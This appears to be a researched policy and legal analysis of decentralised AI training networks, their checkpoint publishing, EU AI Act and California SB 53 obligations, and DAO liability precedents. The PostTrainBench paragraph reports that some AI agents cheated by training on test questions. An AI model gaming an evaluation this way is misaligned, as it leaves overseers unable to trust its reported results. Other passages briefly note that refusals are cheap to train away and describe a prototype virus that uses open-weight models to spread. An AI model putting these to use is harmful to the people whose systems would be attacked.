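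It is difficult to tell how much the training added to Hermes 4.3. Nous Research says the model nearly matches its older Hermes 4 70B, and sometimes beats it, with half as many weights. But the older model was built on a different base model, so some of the improvement may come from ByteDance's Seed-OSS, on which Hermes 4.3 is built. Comparing the Psyche version with the conventionally trained one shows how well the network performs, but not what the training added. To measure that, Nous would have to compare Hermes 4.3 with Seed-OSS itself.

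The models' clearest contribution may be that they refuse fewer requests. Nous says Hermes 4.3 got the best score of all popular models on RefusalBench. The gpt-oss tests showed that removing refusals takes little training, so an attacker with any skill gains little from having Nous do it, while someone who can download a model but not train one gains more.

Reinforcement learning could also add new abilities, and it suits a network well. More than 800 nodes produced attempts for INTELLECT-2, and Epoch reports that producing them used four times as much compute as updating the weights. When that run began, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 409* that success would change how many players could potentially take part in developing general AI.

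Post-training is also getting easier for people without expertise. Clark describes PostTrainBench in the same newsletter issue in which he assesses Covenant-72B. The test gives AI agents ten hours on one H100 chip to improve a small base model. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched models and 51.1% for versions post-trained by the models' own developers. An agent from about six months earlier scored 9.9%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. If agents keep improving, outsiders will find it easier to do the final stage of training themselves when a network keeps only that stage private, as Covenant AI did for a time with its chat version.

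### The case that little is lost

The argument for not worrying yet rests on a comparison with existing open models. OpenAI made the same argument for gpt-oss, but it is much stronger for Covenant-72B. Assuming the same chip speed as for Consilience, Mistral used about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Large 4 on some 4,000 chips over two months, 17 times as much as Covenant-72B used. Mistral has published the weights for Large 4, so anyone looking for a dangerous open model would be unlikely to start with Covenant-72B.

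A modest start-up could also have afforded to train a similar model in a data centre, without relying on strangers. Cruz gives the rental price of eight B200 chips as about $50 an hour. At that rate, a run with an average of 16.9 accepted contributors over 81 days would have cost about $1.6 million.

Supporters also claim benefits. Avraham and colleagues say that frontier training is confined to a handful of data centre operators, and want universities and individuals to contribute the hardware they already own. Nous Research states in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that its mission is to "open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence". Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) goes further and argues that decentralised networks could win the AI race because they use devices that people have already paid for and cheap power wherever it exists. The article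 exaggerates the networks' progress, describing Pluralis's run as using thousands of graphics processors, whereas Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor machines.

Openness does help outsiders to scrutinise a model, and the Marin project shows how much openness is possible. In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of which are used for each token. Hall (2026) says in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team documents the whole run in public, including the design, the data and the expected prediction error. Open Athena (2026) adds in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* that the team published its forecast of the final result in advance, so anyone can check it.

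Marin does all of this on donated chips rather than strangers' computers. The chips come from the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife, and Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports 11 Nvidia systems and a planned total of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times as much as Covenant-72B. Scrutiny is a good reason to publish how a model was made, but a project that trains this way can show everyone its data and mistakes and still test the weights before uploading them. The need for scrutiny is therefore a weak argument for giving every contributor a copy.

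The argument about power has a different problem, in that it depends on the models becoming more capable. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that Clark calls distributed training a "political technology" because it lets people outside the big companies take part. But he also says that it can only change who is at the frontier if it catches up. Long's claim that shared control would make advanced AI less dangerous requires the same thing, since a network can't be a serious counterweight to OpenAI while its models are too weak to matter. The benefit would therefore arrive at about the time the missing interval became dangerous.

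### The case for concern

People who worry about these networks mostly accept that today's models are weak, but they are concerned about what will already be in place when stronger ones arrive. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are convenient to regulate because they are easy to detect and few organisations own them. Epoch makes a similar point about regulation that depends on training happening there. If networks become able to train strong models without these data centres, governments may have to respond after the fact.

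Developers are also forming a habit of publishing checkpoints. Psyche's design uploads one after every epoch. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the unfinished run, announced the first 72-billion-weight checkpoint and called it the most powerful model from decentralised pre-training, so outsiders seem to have received at least one version before the run ended. 0G Labs has promised to publish every checkpoint of its new DiLoCoX-107B run once the run finishes. These companies compete over size and openness, and contributors and token holders will come to expect both. If a network found a dangerous ability in a later model, it could withhold that model only by breaking its promises, at a time when the model was most valuable.

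Supporters reasonably respond that although Covenant-72B will be available forever, permanence doesn't make a weak model more harmful. Practices can also change from one run to the next, because each run still has an initiator. Nous itself chose to drop Consilience, and could just as easily adopt a testing rule for its next model.

The initiator can adopt a new rule between runs, but a rule adopted partway through a run comes too late for weights the contributors already have. The initiator would have to change its practices before the run that produces the dangerous model, without knowing for certain which run that will be. So the easier precautions, such as filtering the training text and rehearsing a pause on a harmless model, are worth adopting early.

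The comparison with existing open models also depends on the companies that set the standard, which can stop publishing, as Long expects them to for financial reasons. The *Fair Observer* article likewise argues that China's open-source developers face an economic problem that decentralised training could solve. If both are right, the networks' models could become the strongest open weights without approaching the frontier. Supporters then couldn't say that others had already released something better, and each release would add more to what attackers can get as the world came to rely on these networks to keep AI open.

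### What would change the answer

The lost interval matters if an attacker could do serious harm with the checkpoint but not with the best public weights, after giving either one as much further training as the attacker could afford. For biology, a usable threshold is OpenAI's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help. There is no sign that Covenant-72B comes near it.

Less capable models can cause some other harms. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that uses open-weight models to break into machines, then runs the models on those machines to find its next targets. The researchers needed only existing public weights and well-designed software around them. A network that published a similar model would add little to this kind of misuse, but the example shows that models well short of the frontier can be dangerous.

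A network training from scratch would need about 17 times the compute used for Covenant-72B to match Mistral Large 4. If the compute it used per run grew fivefold a year from March 2026, it would get there around the end of 2027. At 20-fold a year, it would get there in early 2027. Companies will probably have published stronger models by then, unless they have stopped publishing.

Post-training could get a network there sooner. Its organisers could start from the strongest public weights and use the pooled computers for long reinforcement learning in a field such as cybersecurity. A run much smaller than Covenant-72B could then produce the first checkpoint that ought to have been held back. The organisers would have to test the starting model and each new checkpoint in the same way, because they could infer almost nothing about the difference in capability from total training compute.

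## Who is legally responsible for the release

A network's organisers can choose to test every checkpoint. Whether the law requires anyone to do so depends on who counts as the model's developer, how much computing the run has used and when the model reaches the public. The EU and California have rules on this, written mainly for companies that train a model and then release it. Some of the definitions fit poorly when strangers do the training and a program uploads the results.

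### The provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places the main duties for large language models on the *provider*. Article 3 defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not users pay.

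The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these definitions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Under them, a developer that uploads its model to a repository hosted by someone else is the provider, so Hugging Face isn't responsible as provider for models that others upload to its site.

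In another example, which comes close to describing a training network, different individuals or organisations develop a model for a consortium, and the consortium then places it on the market. The provider is usually "the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium", though it might be the consortium itself. The Commission wants to assess each case separately.

The Commission must mean a person or an organisation by "coordinator". Psyche's coordinator is a smart contract, which can't have legal duties. Nous Research is the obvious candidate for Consilience's coordinator, since it configured the run and later ended it. But the files appeared on the Psyche Foundation's account, so a regulator would have to find out whose name the model was published under and who was acting for whom.

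The Commission lists a first upload to a public hub for direct download as an example of placing a model on the market. This applies even if a network calls its uploads backups for newcomers. A group of hobbyists might be exempt because they aren't engaged in commercial activity, but Nous and Covenant AI would struggle to make that argument.

### Two thresholds and an exemption

The file must also be a *general-purpose AI model*. The Commission's rough test is whether the model can generate language (or images or video from text) and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. INTELLECT-1 is below that threshold, while Consilience and Covenant-72B are above it. A model above the threshold doesn't count if it can do only a narrow task, and a model below it counts if it is unusually versatile.

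Providers of general-purpose models have four ordinary duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and basic information about the model, charge nothing for access, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Covenant-72B's Apache licence meets the last condition. The European Commission also lets providers verify who is downloading the model and place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, so a licence like BLOOM's might qualify. A model trained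 on a network built to Long's plan would not qualify, because its weights would never be public.

The exemption does not cover models that present *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk. Covenant-72B would have needed about 20 times as much training compute to reach the threshold.

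### When the duties begin

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and all later versions from the same provider count as the same model. The Commission expects the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess risks throughout the model's life. However, Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development "prior to" placing a model on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, takes this to mean that the Act does not cover pre-training or post-training until someone deploys the model.

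The disagreement matters for a company that keeps its weights until training ends, but much less for a network that uploads a checkpoint every epoch. Once the network uploads a general-purpose model, that model is on the market, and the exclusion no longer covers later training.

A run like INTELLECT-1 is a harder case because contributors had the weights before outsiders did. The Commission counts copying a model onto a customer's own machines as placing it on the market, but contributors aren't customers and receive the model to train it. That is a good argument that a model in an allowlisted run isn't on the market yet. The argument is weaker for a permissionless run, where anyone in the EU with the hardware can join and keep the copy. The Commission's guidelines don't address this situation.

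Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Consilience passed 10²³ FLOP at about 417 billion tokens, which it would have reached in early June 2025 if training ran at an even pace. Its provider can therefore probably use the 2027 deadline if the checkpoints were public before 2 August 2025.

### California and New York

California's governor approved the Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The law covers "frontier developers", meaning people who have "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

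The words "initiated the training" suit a training network better than the EU definition does, because an initiator can meet them without owning a computer or uploading a file. The definition containing those words also requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the threshold. An initiator could argue that the contributors used the computing. A court might well reject this, since the initiator set up the run in order to use their machines.

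A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Deployment means making the model available for others to use, modify or copy, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Sending weights to contributors is therefore probably not deployment, while a public upload is. A network that uploaded several checkpoints a day would have to decide which were substantially modified.

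Heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. This figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies (DLA Piper, 2025). A start-up that organised a huge training run on other people's computers could stay below the limit, because the computing would not count as revenue. The law also does not make developers liable for what others do with a model (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). It regulates what developers must disclose and lets them decide whether to release a model.

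New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of the usual 15 days. A network that published a checkpoint every eight hours would release nine more by New York's deadline and 45 more by California's.

### Initiator, uploader, contributor or validator

The table shows how both laws apply to the people involved in a run, assuming the run is large enough for each law to cover it.

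| Candidate | Provider under the EU's AI Act? | Frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Probably, if the model appears under its name | Yes, on the most natural reading |
| Uploader | Not if it uploads for the initiator; possibly if it helped to develop the model and publishes it first under its own name | Only if it also trained the model or started the run |
| Contributor | Probably not, because it develops the model for someone else | Probably not, because its share of the computing is too small |
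| Validator | Probably not, unless its operator also organises the run | Probably not, for the same reason |

The validator is the least certain of these cases because its operator has considerable control over development. This uncertainty may not matter for Covenant-72B, since Covenant AI was probably both the initiator and the validator.

Under the EU rules, a leaked model could be public in Europe with no one who legally counts as its provider. If an anonymous contributor uploads a checkpoint before the initiator has published anything, the initiator has developed the model but hasn't placed it on the market. The contributor has made it available but may not have been engaged in commercial activity.

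The Act's rules on market placement and distributors might also impose no duties on people who upload further copies of a checkpoint, even one that has been withdrawn. Only the first supply places a model on the market, and the definition of a "distributor" covers people who pass on AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but does not mention models.

People who fork a model usually escape legal responsibility as well. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Finishing the Consilience checkpoint with annealing and conversation training would take about 2.4% of the original compute. Training away a model's refusals takes even less, although it may increase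 the danger more than a great deal of ordinary training.

### A run that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP midway

A hypothetical start-up plans a permissionless training run of 200 days and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uploads a checkpoint every eight hours. On day 50, the number of contributors doubles and stays at that level.

| Day | What happens | FLOP so far | Checkpoints published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The initiator estimates a total below 10²⁵ | 0 | 0 |
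| 3 | The model has passed 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 9 |
| 50 | Contributors double; the new estimate is 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 150 |
| 64 | Deadline for notifying the Commission | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 192 |
| 150 | The model reaches 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 450 |
| 200 | The run ends | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 600 |

The ordinary duties begin on day 3, reduced by the open-source exemption if the model qualifies. The model won't meet the threshold for systemic risk until day 150, but the provider must notify the Commission before then. Under the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, notification is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider knows on day 50, so it must notify the Commission by day 64.

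The provider, most likely the initiator, submits the notification, which contains the estimated amount of computing and how the provider calculated it. Contributors and the validator don't have to notify anyone. If the start-up had planned 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the beginning, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, possibly before anyone joined. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, and the start-up's first estimate plus 30% is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a careful initiator might notify the Commission on day 0.

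The initiator can argue that its model doesn't present systemic risk because it is well behind the most advanced models. This would be a strong argument today, since xAI trained Grok 4 with about 50 times the threshold amount of compute. But the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the provider never sends a notification, the Commission can itself designate the model as presenting systemic risk and impose a fine.

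On day 150 the open-source exemption ends. The provider then has to protect the model against theft, even though 450 checkpoints are public and every contributor has the latest version. It could protect only later versions, and to do so it would have to end the public uploads and limit contributors to an allowlist, so the run would no longer be permissionless.

The older checkpoints remain public, and the provider's risk assessment should presumably cover them too, because the Commission regards all stages of a run as one model. The guidelines don't explain whether a weak checkpoint from day 3 acquires the status of its successor. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The start-up could delete its uploads,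 but it couldn't do any of these things to a copy on someone else's disk, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the person who has that copy.

The initiator could also stop at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay below the threshold. If someone else then trained the last checkpoint with another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, because compute behind reused weights counts under the guidelines. But the newcomer would have added only 22% of the original compute, so they wouldn't be a provider under the one-third test. On a literal reading, nobody would have to notify the Commission. This gap exists for any checkpoint between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could close it in a particular case, because the one-third test is only indicative.

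None of this would make the start-up a frontier developer in California, where the threshold is seven times the size of the whole run.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small start-up, the maximum fine would be €15 million, many times what it would have cost to rent the computers used to train Covenant-72B.

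The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The second set is more relevant to the networks because open-source providers must also publish a training summary. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, and there is no sign that a training network was among them.

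The office has limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. A network with a much weaker model is unlikely to be its next priority.

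### Ooki DAO and Lido DAO

If the founders of a network gave up their keys and left, a regulator looking for someone to fine might find only token holders, contributors and software. American courts have dealt with a similar situation in cases about *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), groups that manage a project through votes by token holders, often without registering a company.

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The founders' company had transferred control to token holders, which the CFTC argued was an attempt to escape the law. A federal judge in California let the CFTC deliver the lawsuit through the website's help chat and a post on its forum. Nobody defended the DAO in court, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, holding that the DAO was an unincorporated association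 subject to commodities law. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down.

No one argued the other side, so the judgment is a weak precedent. The court also didn't decide which individual token holders would have to pay.

Lido DAO runs a service for holders of the cryptocurrency Ether. An investor called Samuels bought its tokens on an exchange, lost money, and sued the DAO and four large token holders, arguing that they were partners in an unregistered business. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, Goldman identifies the three investors who had bought most of the original tokens as Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly.

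According to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, a company called Dolphin CL appeared in the case this time to prevent a default judgment, and argued that Lido was just software. In November 2024 the judge rejected that argument and applied the ordinary test for a partnership, quoted in The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. Under that test, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to".

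The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge decides only whether the plaintiff would have a case if his allegations were true. The allegations against the investors were specific, and Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* mentions a public statement by Andreessen Horowitz that it was taking part in governance. The judge acknowledged that it was unclear exactly who the partners might be, and no later ruling in the case appears to have settled this.

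Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, warned that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable. His firm was a defendant, and his warning goes further than the decision. The judge dismissed the claims against the fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels hadn't plausibly alleged that it was actively involved.

A federal appeals court held eight days later that the US Treasury couldn't impose sanctions on certain smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service for concealing cryptocurrency payments, because nobody could own or change them. A coordinator whose founders had given up their keys might be similarly hard to sanction, but that wouldn't protect the people who organised a training run with it.

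### Contributors as partners

It is uncertain whether contributors to a training run resemble the investors in Lido. Partners share ownership and profits, while someone who receives a fixed payment for computing is more like a supplier. American partnership law generally doesn't treat payment for services as a share of profits. Contributors also lack control, since Covenant AI changed its training plan several times without any reported vote. A volunteer network might not be a for-profit business, but it could still be an unincorporated association.

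Legal responsibility could depend on the design of the network. If contributors owned the model, as Long proposes, they would look much more like co-owners of a business. Giving them a vote on whether to release the model would have a similar effect, because they would have taken part in the decision at issue in a later lawsuit. Partners can be personally liable for all of a partnership's debts, so a contributor with one server might prefer not to have a vote.

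A network can reduce this risk by forming a company or foundation, which would also give regulators an entity to contact. But even if a court treated the contributors as partners, the plaintiff would still need to show that releasing the weights broke a law or violated a duty to the person harmed. Samuels relied on rules about selling securities, and the CFTC relied on rules about trading. No equally clear rule prohibits publishing a model. Both rulings also came from trial courts in California, which don't bind courts elsewhere.

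### Proposals for decentralised training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 governance paper, warns of *compute structuring*, in which developers split a training run among several suppliers so that none of them sees its full size. It also argues that export controls are still useful, since a network needs advanced chips wherever they are.

Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, which the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, are meant to identify who is training large models, but they would work poorly for permissionless networks. At the chip speed and price assumed for Consilience, a server with eight chips performs about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days and costs about $38,000 to rent. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 360 such servers. If each had a different customer, each would account for less than 0.3% of the run. A rule with a threshold low enough to include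 these customers would also cover a large number of ordinary ones, and it would still not cover people who own their machines.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding EU duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results. A network with a public record of its training steps would be fairly easy to check, but the Commission would first need to know that the run existed and whom to ask.

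Governments could instead require an initiator to name a legally responsible organisation before contributors join, and to publish its plans for testing and stopping. California's definition already points to the initiator, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. A company could easily meet this requirement. It would be harder for a volunteer project such as BigScience, which never became a legal entity, because one participant might have to accept responsibility for everyone. An anonymous group abroad could ignore it.

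Lowering the computing thresholds would bring more networks under the rules, but it would also affect open research. A threshold low enough to cover Covenant-72B would also cover Marin's larger and publicly documented run. The European Commission faced a similar problem. It replaced the marker it first proposed with 10²³ after finding that several of its examples below 10²³ were research models from non-commercial groups. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a network could hardly rely on that exemption after offering its weights to everyone for any purpose.
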